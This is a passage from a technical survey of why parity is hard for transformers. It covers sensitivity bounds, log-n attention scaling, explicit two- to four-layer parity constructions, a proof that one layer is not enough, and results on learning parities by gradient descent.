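Finally, the limit assumes that the parameters are the same at every length. Hahn notes that for any maximum length there is a transformer with perfect accuracy or cross-entropy on all shorter strings. As the maximum rises, the number of heads, the number of layers or the size of the parameters must also grow. A transformer may therefore still do well on the lengths that occur in practice.

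### When all four hold

Kövér and colleagues show how restrictive the premises are in combination. They take a transformer with ε above zero and parameters from a bounded set, and require an output of at least ξ for "yes" and at most −ξ for "no", where ξ is the margin. Suppose a function gives both answers at length N. Changing a "yes" string into a "no" string one bit at a time must change the answer at some step, so two strings that differ in one bit must have outputs at least 2ξ apart. But flipping one bit moves the output by at most C/N for some constant C. When N exceeds C/(2ξ), the network therefore cannot compute any such function with the required margin, and can only answer "yes" to every string of that length or "no" to every one.

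This result applies to MAJORITY and the language of all 1s, but not to the language of even-length strings, since the answer there depends only on length.

A second result covers strings of every length. With ε above zero, the output also changes smoothly with the parameters, at a rate that does not depend on the string. Two parameter settings that compute different functions with margin ξ must therefore be some minimum distance apart, so only a limited number of such settings fit in a bounded space. The number of functions that the architecture can compute with that margin thus has an upper limit that does not grow with N, while the number of Boolean functions on N bits is 2 to the power 2^N, which is about 4.3 billion for N = 5 and has 309 digits for N = 10.

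### The trouble with FIRST

The bound applies equally to FIRST, since changing the first bit changes the answer, yet transformers learn FIRST well at moderate lengths. Hahn and Rofin cite this as a case where transformers do better than the theory predicts. Kövér and colleagues trained 50 transformers on each of several languages, and the networks learned FIRST and MAJORITY but not PARITY. Kövér and colleagues attribute the gap between their theorem and the result on FIRST to the theorem being asymptotic, so the length at which failure must begin may be longer than the lengths in use.

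This is a serious objection to the lemma as an explanation of why parity is hard, because a bound that rules out every non-constant function cannot explain why one is harder than another.

Dilution does affect FIRST on longer strings, though. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them at length 1,000, averaging over 20 runs. No training length gave perfect accuracy, and networks trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing. Networks trained on shorter strings gave less weight to the first position of the test strings.

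A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose one head takes a weighted vote in which each 1 counts for "yes" and each 0 for "no", and the first position's score is 2 higher than the others'. The first bit then counts e², or about 7.4, times as much as any other. On 10 random bits, the others outvote it only if all nine differ from it, which happens in 0.2% of strings. On 100 bits they outvote it about 21% of the time, and on 1,000 bits about 40%. Training on 10-bit strings does little to raise the score further, because the vote already matches the first bit almost every time.

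### Scaling the scores by log n

Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply all attention scores by log n before the softmax. If the first position's score is 1 higher than the others, its lead becomes log n and its weight becomes n times that of any other position. At every length, the first position then has more weight than the other n − 1 combined. The scores now grow with n, so the bound, which assumes fixed limits, no longer applies. With this change, the transformers trained on FIRST at each of the four training lengths reached perfect accuracy and cross-entropy at length 1,000.

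Chiang and Cholak also tested the change on English-to-Vietnamese translation. When they trained a model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested it on longer ones, scaling raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths.

Developers of long-context language models now use similar scaling. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified model that log n is the critical scaling factor. A much smaller factor makes all the token vectors collapse to a single direction, and a much larger one makes each token attend only to itself. In an experiment in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant factor of 1.5 helped a model find a planted passage in longer texts, and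 a factor that grew logarithmically with position helped more.

The best factor is not always log n. If one position's score leads all others by the same gap g and the factor is β, its weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−βg)), which stays level if βg grows like log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many other scores lie within each distance of the highest, which explains why earlier proposals ranged from √(log n) to (log n)². According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), heads also differ in how much scaling they need, so one factor for the whole network is not enough.

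Scaling helps FIRST because a head can put most of its weight on the one bit that matters. It does not help PARITY in the same way, because all n bits matter and their weights must add up to 1. For networks with ε above zero, Hahn and Rofin show that the sensitivity of the output is at most a constant times log n on all but a tiny share of strings, and that the constant does not depend on how large the scores in the first layer are. PARITY needs a sensitivity of n, compared with 1 for FIRST.

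The exception for a few strings is necessary because a head can give every 1 a very high score and every 0 a very low one, and so detect whether the string contains a 1. On the all-0 string, flipping any bit completely changes the head's result. A random string contains many 1s, so one more or one fewer makes little difference.

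## Transformers that do compute parity, and how many layers they need

The 1/n bound limits how confident a soft-attention transformer can be about parity, but its output may still fall slightly on the correct side of the threshold. Chiang and Cholak proved that this is possible at every length by writing down the parameters of such a transformer. PARITY was already easy to write in RASP, a programming language modelled on transformers, but RASP programs can use attention patterns and per-position functions that a real softmax transformer may lack. Chiang and Cholak's network uses ordinary softmax attention, has two layers with two heads each, and stores nine numbers at each position.

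### Count, mark, read

The 1986 network compares k, the number of 1s, with each number from 1 to n, using one hidden unit per comparison. A transformer's feedforward layer has a fixed number of hidden units, but the same layer runs at every position. Chiang and Cholak's transformer therefore compares k with i at position i.

The network reads an extra token, CLS, placed before the string at position 0, and gives its answer there. The length n counts this token too, so a string of five bits has n = 6. The vector at position i starts with three entries that show which symbol is there, followed by i/n and cos(iπ), which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network then works in three steps.

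1. In the first layer, a head scores all positions equally. Its average over the 1s is k/n, and its average over the CLS token is 1/n. Every position receives both numbers.
2. The first feedforward layer computes max(0, k − i − 1)/n, max(0, k − i)/n and max(0, k − i + 1)/n, and adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1. The sum is 1/n at position i = k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
3. In the second layer, CLS averages the marks with two heads. One head gives each odd position e^(2c) times the weight of an even position, where c is any positive constant, and the other head does the reverse. The network subtracts the second average from the first. The difference s is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

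The output is the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the logit. If the string has no 1s, the mark is on CLS at position 0, which is even, so this case needs no special treatment.

The table follows 10110 through the network, with c = 1.

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | CLS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| i/n | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
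| Weight, first head | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Weight, second head | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

Here k/n is 3/6, which matches i/n at position 3. The first head returns 0.294/6 and the second 0.040/6, so the logit is about 0.042 and the probability about 0.51. The network accepts the string by a narrow margin.

For even n, the logit is 2·tanh(c)/n² if k is odd and the negative of that if k is even. With n = 6 and c = 1 this is 2·tanh(1)/36, the 0.042 above. At n = 100 it is about 0.00015. The denominator is squared because the mark has height 1/n and the second layer then dilutes it by another factor of about n. A larger c hardly helps, since tanh(c) is never more than 1. A larger output weight raises the logit, but for any fixed weight the logit still shrinks as n grows. If the weight multiplies the logit by 10,000, the result is 1.5 at n =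 100 and 0.015 at n = 1,000.

If n is odd, there is one more even position than odd ones, since position 0 counts as even, and the two heads' weights no longer mirror each other. The logit is then (n + 1)·sinh(2c)/(nZ₁Z₂) for odd k and −(n − 1)·sinh(2c)/(nZ₁Z₂) for even k, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the denominators of the two softmaxes. (For odd n and odd k, the paper's appendix prints cosh where the calculation gives sinh. Both are positive, so the answer is the same.)

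This imbalance is also why Chiang and Cholak did not copy the 1986 scheme directly. That scheme switches on every unit up to k and relies on neighbouring units cancelling each other. With unequal weights on odd and even positions, they would not cancel exactly, and the errors would add up. Their construction uses a single mark, so it does not need cancellation.

Chiang and Cholak programmed the network and tested it on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. It classified every string correctly, but its cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit, as the 1/n bound predicts.

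### Restoring confidence with layer norm

Layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector, which would change the numbers this network stores. Chiang and Cholak therefore store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always 0 and layer norm only rescales the vector. The rescaling does not change the network's answers, partly because the feedforward layers add no constants, so scaling their input scales their output equally.

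They then add a third layer to raise the probability of the correct answer. Its attention does nothing, and its feedforward layer sets every entry to 0 except two, which become s and −s. If ε = 0, layer norm turns s into √(d/2) when s is positive and −√(d/2) when it is negative, where d is the number of entries. With 18 entries (nine numbers and their negatives), this is 3 or −3, however small s was. If the output layer doubles it, the logit is 6 or −6, so the probability of the correct answer is 0.998 and the cross-entropy is about 0.004 bits at every length. This works for any language that a transformer with ε = 0 recognises, and a larger output weight brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

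With ε = 0, layer norm is not Lipschitz-continuous, so the 1/n bound does not apply. With ε = 0.00001, layer norm increases a logit of 0.00015 to only about 0.05. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, layer norm with ε above zero lowered the cross-entropy, but it still rose towards 1 as the strings got longer. With ε = 0, the cross-entropy did not depend on length.

The original definition of layer norm has no ε, but every implementation Chiang and Cholak knew of adds one for numerical stability. They conclude that confidence is probably not a very useful measure of expressivity, since it can depend on such small details.

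### Looking up position k

Reading the sign of position k is a lookup. Lookups are simplest with average hard attention, where a head averages over the positions tied for the highest score. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) collect methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters, and point out that a lookup combined with periodic positional encodings recognises PARITY.

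One of their lookups uses a positional encoding that contains j and j², and gives position j the score 2kj − j². This equals k² − (k − j)², so it is highest at j = k. Dividing every score by n leaves the highest position unchanged, so the head can use k/n and 1/n, which the first layer of Chiang and Cholak's network supplies. For 10110, the scores at positions 0 to 5 are 0, 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, each divided by 6. The head selects position 3 and returns its sign, −1, so k is odd. The head returns exactly 1 or −1 at every input length.

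Softmax blurs this choice. At n = 100 the scores of position k and its neighbours differ by only 0.01, so their weights differ by about 1%. According to a bound quoted in the cookbook, softmax and hard attention weights differ by at most 2n·e^(−g) in total, where g is the gap between the highest score and the next. To keep this bound below ¼, g has to exceed log(8n), which is 6.7 at n = 100 and 9.0 at n = 1,000, so the scores would need multiplying by about 670 and 9,000 respectively. A network for strings up to some maximum length can have such a factor in its parameters. A network that must work at every length might get sharp scores from fast-growing positional encodings, and Yang and colleagues mention powers such as i³ for this purpose.

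Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe another PARITY network from the cookbook. It has two layers, works with a causal mask and needs no positional encoding apart from a special token at the start. However, it uses hard attention and layer norm with ε = 0, and they note that standard gradient training cannot use either.

One of the cookbook's recipes uses layer norm with ε = 0 to count. With a causal mask and a start token, position i can compute k/i and 1/i, where k is the count so far. Layer norm then ignores scale, so it turns (k/i, 1/i, −k/i, −1/i) into the same result as (k, 1, −k, −1). This result depends on k but not on i, and for k = 3 it is always (1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45). However, the results for neighbouring counts get closer together as the counts grow, which makes them harder to separate with softmax.

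### Encodings that do not depend on the length

In Chiang and Cholak's network, the encoding at position i contains i/n, so adding one symbol to the string changes the encodings of all the others. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, avoid this with an encoding that depends only on i. Their network has three softmax layers and no layer norm. They define parity the other way round, so their network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. They use no CLS token, so n is the number of bits.

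The first layer computes functions of n. For example, it can compute log n if the encoding contains 0 at position 1 and i·log i − (i − 1)·log(i − 1) at each later position i. A head that averages these values over positions 1 to n outputs log n, because all the terms in their sum cancel except n·log n. The same method works for any function of n.

The second layer averages the bits, giving each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of α/n, with α = 1/100. The result is

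γ = k / [k + (n − k)·α/n] = 1 / (1 + α/k − α/n).

This is close to 1 − α/k + α/n. Position i can compare γ with 1 − α/i + α/n, because it only has to add a term that depends on i to one that depends on n. Comparing k/n with i/n would require multiplying i by 1/n, which a feedforward layer cannot do exactly.

Each position then computes how far apart the two numbers are, with small quadratic corrections. For 10110, the distances at positions 1 to 5 are about 0.0066, 0.0016, 0.00001, 0.0008 and 0.0013, so position 3 has the smallest. The third layer multiplies the distances by −f(n), where f(n) is a large number that depends only on n, and uses the results as attention scores. The head then takes a weighted average of the signs, which are +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. With f(5) = 10,000, position 3 gets more than 99.9% of the weight and the average is −0.9995, which means that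 10110 has an odd number of 1s.

Because α/k is undefined for a string without 1s, the network also computes 1/(2n) − k/n, which is positive only if k = 0. It outputs the larger of the two results.

This construction has two drawbacks. Kozachinskiy and Steifer choose f(n) "large enough" without saying how fast it has to grow. Every position also needs γ, which depends on the whole string, so the network does not work with a causal mask.

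### Four layers that also work with a causal mask

With a causal mask, only the last position can attend to the whole string, so it must hold everything that depends on k. Kozachinskiy and colleagues do this with four softmax layers and no layer norm.

The last layer is meant to give position i a score of −T·(F + A + C/i)², where F depends mainly on k, A depends on n, C is a constant and T is a large number of about n¹⁰. The terms are chosen so that the square is almost 0 at i = k and larger elsewhere. An attention score is a dot product, so it is a sum of products in which one factor comes from the reading position and the other from position i. Expanding the square gives such a sum, apart from terms that are the same for every i and so don't affect the softmax. One of the factors requires T·F, the product of a number that depends on n and a number that depends on k. Feedforward layers cannot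 multiply, so the construction uses an attention layer to compute this product.

1. The first layer splits the string into M strings, where M is a fixed even number. String number r keeps the bits at positions that leave remainder r on division by M, and has 0s elsewhere, except for an extra 1 at position r + 1. With M = 2, for example, 10110 becomes 10010 and 11100. The extra 1s ensure that no string is without 1s, and since M is even they do not change the overall parity. The split also keeps k below a small fraction of n in each string, which the later approximations need.
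2. For each string, the second layer computes γ = 10/(1 + α/k − α/n) at the last position, using the same kind of weighted average as Kozachinskiy and Steifer. The result is between 5 and 10.
3. In the third layer, position i has a score of γ·log i, so its weight is proportional to i^γ. The head averages the encoding i¹⁰ with these weights. The result is about n¹⁰·(γ + 1)/(γ + 11), which is 0.524·n¹⁰ for γ = 10 and 0.522·n¹⁰ for γ = 9.9. This is the product that the last layer needs.
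4. The fourth layer uses that product in its scores. The values of 1/i at neighbouring positions differ by at least about 1/n², so the squares differ by at least about 1/n⁴, and multiplying by n¹⁰ leaves a gap of order n⁶. Softmax therefore gives position k almost all the weight, and the average of the signs is close to 1 or −1. The feedforward layer then combines the M signs into one answer.

10010 has two 1s, so its sign is +1, and 11100 has three, so its sign is −1. Exactly one of the two strings is odd, so the original string is odd.

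The margin stays constant as the strings grow. This does not contradict the 1/n bound, which requires bounded positional encodings, because the encodings here grow like i¹⁰ with position i. Kozachinskiy and colleagues regard the network as feasible at practical lengths because this growth is at most polynomial. However, i¹⁰ exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, from about position 7,100.

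| Construction | Layers | Attention | Masking | Positional encoding | Layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2, or 3 with a constant margin | softmax | none | i/n and ±1, depends on the length | ε = 0 for a constant margin, otherwise optional |
| Yang and colleagues, the cookbook | 2 | hard | causal | none, only a start token | ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | softmax | none | independent of the length, no bound on growth | none |
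| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | softmax | causal or none | independent of the length, polynomial growth | none |

Without layer norm, Chiang and Cholak's network meets every assumption of the 1/n bound, so its margin must shrink as n grows. Each of the other networks violates at least one assumption by using layer norm with ε = 0, hard attention, or encodings that grow with n.

### One layer is not enough

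All of these networks have at least two layers. In 2025 Kozachinskiy and Steifer still listed as an open problem whether one layer could be enough. Researchers had two methods for proving limits on one-layer transformers, and neither works for parity. The first splits the input between two people and measures how much they must communicate to find the answer. For parity one bit is enough, since one person can tell the other the parity of their half. The second counts the different functions that arise when one part of the input is treated as a parameter. Parity gives only two, the parity of the remaining bits and its opposite.

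Kozachinskiy and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by using average sensitivity instead. They consider a one-layer transformer with any fixed width and number of heads, and allow unlimited numerical precision and any positional encoding, even one that depends on n. Masking makes no difference because the last position, where the model gives its answer, sees the whole input either way.

**Heads return ratios.** All strings of length n that end in 0 give the same query at the last position, and strings that end in 1 can be treated separately in the same way. The score of position i then depends only on its bit x(i), on i and on n, so its exponential is u if the bit is 0 and v if it is 1. This equals u + (v − u)·x(i), which has degree 1 in the bits, as does the sum over all positions. Every number that a head returns is therefore one degree-1 polynomial divided by another. For example,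 if a 1 has score 2, a 0 has score 0 and the head averages the bits, it returns 7.39k/(6.39k + n), where k is the number of 1s.

After the attention, the network only adds, multiplies by constants, applies max(0, x) and compares outputs. Each of these steps can be written using addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. For instance, y = max(0, x) means that y = 0 if x < 0 and y = x otherwise, and a ratio y = a/b becomes y·b = a. The formula introduces each intermediate result with "there exists a number y such that …". The network's answer is therefore the truth value of one formula, which is the same for every n apart from the polynomials inserted into it.

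Tarski and Seidenberg proved that any such formula has an equivalent without the quantifier "there exists". For example, "there exists a y with y·y = b" is equivalent to b ≥ 0. The equivalent formula consists of a fixed number of polynomial equations and inequalities. Substituting the degree-1 polynomials from the heads gives polynomials in the bits whose number and degree don't grow with n. The signs of these polynomials determine the answer.

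**Signs of low-degree polynomials are not very sensitive.** Kane proved in 2014 that if the sign of a polynomial of degree D in n bits decides a yes-or-no question, the average sensitivity is at most √n times a power of log n and a constant, both of which depend only on D. When flipping a bit changes the network's answer, it must change the sign of at least one of the polynomials. The average sensitivity of the network is therefore at most the sum of theirs, which is still about √n up to powers of log n. (A polynomial may also equal exactly 0. Kozachinskiy and colleagues handle this by replacing each polynomial P with P + δ and P − δ for a tiny δ, whose signs together show whether P is positive, negative or zero.)

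PARITY has average sensitivity n, which eventually exceeds any such bound, so no one-layer transformer of this kind computes it at every length. The bound is nearly tight, since one layer with one head computes MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity grows like √n. The bound's constants depend on the size of the network in a complicated way, so the theorem does not give the length at which a particular network must fail.

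The argument from *Perceptrons* would not have been enough here. It averages one polynomial over all rearrangements of the input and counts how often the result can cross a threshold. A feedforward layer with max(0, x) leads to several polynomials combined by "and" and "or", and averaging does not preserve such combinations, whereas sensitivities can be added.

The proof assumes a network without layer norm, but the argument should also work with it. The output of layer norm before the attention still depends on only one bit per position, and the square root in layer norm after the attention is easy to express, since y = √v means that y ≥ 0 and y·y = v. The choice of max(0, x) matters more, because many current models use smoother functions such as GELU, which involves the normal distribution and can't be expressed exactly with only addition, multiplication and comparison.

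The theorem also applies only to networks of fixed size. For strings of one given length n, one layer is enough if the feedforward layer has n hidden units. An attention head computes k/n, and the units compare it with n thresholds, as in the 1986 network. If the width is fixed, the feedforward layer at the last position has too few units to do this for long strings. In a two-layer network, the first feedforward layer runs at all n positions and the second attention layer collects the results, so the number of comparisons grows with the string while the number of parameters stays fixed, as happens with Chiang and Cholak's marks.

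The minimum number of layers needed to compute PARITY is therefore two. The theorem rules out only one-layer transformers, so it does not show that the three-layer and four-layer networks are the shallowest possible under their own restrictions.

### Why threshold circuits do not rule parity out

Unique hard attention fails on parity because everything it computes lies in AC0 and parity does not. For heads that average, the known upper bound is larger. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), in its review of earlier work, gives TC0 as the upper bound for average hard attention. TC0 adds majority gates to AC0, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the same upper bound for soft attention if the bits used to store each number grow only in proportion to log n.

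The reason is roughly that lookup tables can replace whatever the network does at a single position, as in the circuit proof for hard attention, but an attention head also has to add up n numbers and divide by a total. Constant-depth circuits can do this with majority gates, but not without them.

A TC0 upper bound on transformers does not rule out PARITY, because PARITY is in TC0. A majority gate with some extra inputs fixed to 0 or 1 can test whether k, the number of 1s in the input, is at least i. A circuit for PARITY on inputs of length n uses n of these gates, one for each i from 1 to n. For every odd i, it combines "k ≥ i" with "not k ≥ i + 1", which is true only if k = i, and an OR gate joins the results. For 10110, the five tests give 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the combination for i = 3 is true and the circuit outputs odd. The circuit has about 2n gates and three or four levels at every length.

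The bound of log n bits does not exclude PARITY either. Storing k/n takes about log n bits, and Chiang and Cholak's logit of order 1/n² takes about twice as many, or about 10 and 20 bits at position 1,000. The encoding i¹⁰ in the four-layer network takes about 100 bits at that position if written out in full, which is still a constant multiple of log n.

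## Learning parity by gradient descent: unknown bits and all bits

A two-layer transformer can compute PARITY, but training still has to find the right parameters. Research on this covers two problems, both called parity, that are hard for gradient descent for different reasons. In k-parity, the learner has to work out from labelled examples which k of the n bits matter. For strings of 40 bits, there are 91,390 possible sets of four relevant bits. In PARITY, every bit matters, so the learner does not have to search for the relevant ones.

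### No credit for a near miss

Finding the relevant bits would be easy if a partly correct guess did better than a wrong one. The table shows three different parities of three bits.

| String | Bits 1 and 2 | Bits 1 and 3 | Bits 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | even | even | even |
| 001 | even | odd | odd |
| 010 | odd | even | odd |
| 011 | odd | odd | even |
| 100 | odd | odd | odd |
| 101 | odd | even | even |
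| 110 | even | odd | even |
| 111 | even | even | odd |

Any two columns agree on exactly four of the eight strings. Two parities give different answers when the bits that belong to only one of the two sets contain an odd number of 1s, which happens for exactly half of all strings. A learner that has found three of the four relevant bits but has the last one wrong is therefore right 50% of the time.

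This depends on the strings being uniformly random. If each bit were 1 only a tenth of the time, the first two columns would agree on 82% of strings, and a nearly correct guess would be detectable. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites several results in which networks learn parities efficiently from such uneven data.

### How little a gradient reveals

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the average loss responds to it. Let p(x) be the network's output, let h(x) be the correct answer, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let the loss be ½(p(x) − h(x))². For a weight w, let g(x) be the rate at which p(x) changes with w. The gradient for w is then

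average of p(x)·g(x) − average of h(x)·g(x).

Only the second average, the correlation between g and the target parity, depends on the target. The 2ⁿ parities on n bits are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular axes in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². The average squared correlation is therefore the average of g² divided by 2ⁿ.

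Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) prove this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* for any differentiable network, any set of uncorrelated targets and several common losses. If g has a typical size of 1 and n is 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about 0.00003. An average over 1,000 random examples has an error of about 0.03, a thousand times larger. Detecting that part would take about a billion examples, roughly the number of 30-bit strings.

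They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n units on randomly chosen parities. The networks were large enough to represent every parity, but their accuracy stayed at chance at around n = 30.

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) had already described this kind of learner in general terms. A statistical query algorithm never sees individual examples and receives only estimates of averages, such as how often the first bit is 1 when the label is odd. The gradient over a large batch is one such estimate. Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm learns parities. If the label depends on only k of the n bits, there are fewer candidate parities, and Barak and colleagues put the minimum at about nᵏ queries when each estimate has a constant error.

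Kearns's model allows worst-case errors, whereas the errors in a random batch are random. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the lower bound therefore does not directly apply to ordinary gradient descent.

### Solving equations instead

The examples contain plenty of information. For n = 30 and k = 3 there are 4,060 candidate subsets, so choosing one takes about 12 bits of information, and each label can supply up to one bit.

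Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can extract this information. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i matters and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Suppose 110 is odd, 011 is even and 111 is even:

- v₁ + v₂ = 1
- v₂ + v₃ = 0
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

The first and third equations give v₃ = 1, the second then gives v₂ = 1, and the first gives v₁ = 0. The relevant bits are therefore 2 and 3. In general, a number of examples proportional to n is enough, and the computation takes polynomial time for any k.

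Noiseless k-parity is therefore hard because the learner relies on averages. According to Shoshani and Shamir, earlier work by Abbe and Sandon implies that stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn any parity if the architecture and starting weights are contrived so that training carries out Gaussian elimination, though nobody trains such networks in practice.

Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because it combines many equations and one error can spoil the result. If 5% of labels are wrong, a set of 40 equations is free of errors only 13% of the time. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem*, found an algorithm for noisy parities that is only slightly faster than exponential. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that even sparse noisy parities take about nᵏ steps to learn, and several cryptographic schemes rely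 on this.

### A long plateau, then success

The number nᵏ is manageable when k is small, and Barak and colleagues found that ordinary training comes close to it. They trained 15 kinds of network, mostly small feedforward ones, on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with k = 2, 3 and 4. For every combination of size, loss, initialisation and batch size, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

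The error stayed near 50% for most of training, then fell suddenly. The finishing times do not fit random search, although the sudden drop looks like it. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some of the million runs should have finished very early, but none did. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar times, even when the training examples differed.

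Barak and colleagues explain the success with a single hidden unit whose weights all equal 1. They write the bits as +1 and −1, and the unit outputs their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss falls as the correlation between this output and the label rises. The gradient for weight i then has the same size as the average of label × xᵢ, counting only strings where the sum is positive.

If bit i is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit, since xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The sum is positive when most of the bits are +1, and for small k this majority vote correlates more strongly with a parity of k − 1 bits than with one of k + 1 bits. With n = 5 and k = 2, for example, the gradients have size 0.1875 for the two relevant weights and 0.0625 for the other three. One accurate gradient is therefore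 enough to identify the relevant bits.

The gradient signal shrinks quickly as k grows. For n = 29, the relevant gradients have size 0.075 at k = 2 and 0.0028 at k = 4. The second is about 27 times smaller, so estimating it with the same relative accuracy takes about 730 times as many examples. This agrees with the counting argument, which limits the size of the signal but does not make it zero.

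The plateau arises because this progress does not immediately affect the answers. In a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, the gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, so these weights grow slowly at first and then faster. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3 and long enough strings, this network has an error of at least 49% for almost all of its training time.

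Their proof for an ordinary feedforward network requires starting weights of +1 and −1 and a batch of about nᵏ examples, but the experiments also worked with Gaussian weights and batches of one. However, the number of steps followed the power law only for small n and grew faster on longer strings.

### When every bit matters

The number of candidate parities of k out of n bits is largest when k is half of n. For 30 bits, there are about 155 million parities of 15 bits, 4,060 of 27 bits and one of all 30. With one candidate, the bound on the gradient signal divides by 1, so it rules out nothing. A statistical query algorithm needs no queries, because it can output the parity of all bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the full parity is not hard in their sense, and mention a recurrent network that solves it.

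Standard feedforward networks still fail to learn it once n is moderately large. Shoshani and Shamir point out that any proof of this must be about a particular kind of network and training method, because a fixed function can always be "learned" by an algorithm that just returns it.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that the starting weights can determine whether a network with one hidden layer of max(0, x) units learns the full parity. If every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, training learns it in a number of steps polynomial in n. With Gaussian random starting weights, accuracy stays at chance unless the number of steps is exponential in n.

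If the weights and bits are all ±1, flipping any bit changes a unit's weighted sum by 2. For five bits the possible sums are 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, and strings with neighbouring sums have opposite parities. Each hidden unit's sum therefore determines the parity, much like the count of 1s in the 1986 network. Training only has to combine the units so that the output alternates from one sum to the next. Abbe and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent on the output weights can do this, with about n⁴ hidden units, or about n² if each unit's output is capped.

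With Gaussian weights, each bit changes the sum by a different amount. If three bits have weights 5, 2 and 1, the sum is positive exactly when the first bit is, which gives no information about the parity. With three equal weights, the sign of the sum is the majority, which matches the parity on only two of the eight strings, so the opposite of the majority matches it on the other six.

The gap is much wider for larger n. With equal weights and 101 bits, the known formula for majority gives a correlation of size 0.04 between a unit being active and the full parity. With Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir prove a bound that puts the root mean square of this correlation below 0.00001. The gradient depends on such correlations, so it is much smaller than the noise their training method adds at each step, and the weights move at random. They prove this for every fixed parity with enough relevant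 bits, including the full parity.

The constants in their theorem are large. With 1,000 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it applies only above about 1,100 relevant bits, so it does not cover the failures seen in experiments on 30 or 50 bits. Both negative results use the correlation loss, which practitioners rarely use to train classifiers.

Abbe and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pattern extends further. They trained networks with three hidden layers on strings of 50 bits, using the more common hinge loss and seven random seeds. Networks that started from ±1 weights learned the full parity. Adding more Gaussian noise to those weights lowered the final accuracy. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.2, the networks learned something at 50 bits but nothing on longer strings.

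The networks also did not learn when Abbe and colleagues set half of the ±1 weights to zero, probably because a unit with a zero weight ignores the corresponding bit, and a function that ignores any bit is uncorrelated with the full parity. Weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 did not work either. The ±1 weights work because they treat every bit equally, and every bit matters equally in parity.

### Transformers on the two problems

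Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control what stays in memory. They trained both on 30,000 random strings of 40 bits and tested them on 10,000 others, tuning the settings extensively. The results were opposite on the two problems:

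| Task on 40 bits | Possible targets | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 unknown bits | 91,390 | learned it | 100% on training strings, about 50% on new ones |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | struggled even on training strings | learned it |

The full parity has only one possible target, but this did not help the transformers, so their difficulty with it cannot be searching for the relevant bits. An LSTM, by contrast, can update a running parity as it reads, but for 4-parity it must also learn which four positions to count. Both kinds of network learned both tasks on strings of up to 20 bits, whereas Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers failed on the full parity of eight bits. Such results therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

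The transformers could also learn 4-parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Wrong labels do less harm when a method averages over examples than when it solves equations. If 10% of the labels are wrong, every correlation with the label shrinks to 80% of its size. With 1,000 training strings, however, the transformers memorised the examples without finding the rule. Bhattamishra and colleagues also could not get them to generalise well with five relevant bits out of 100, which gives about 75 million candidate sets of bits.

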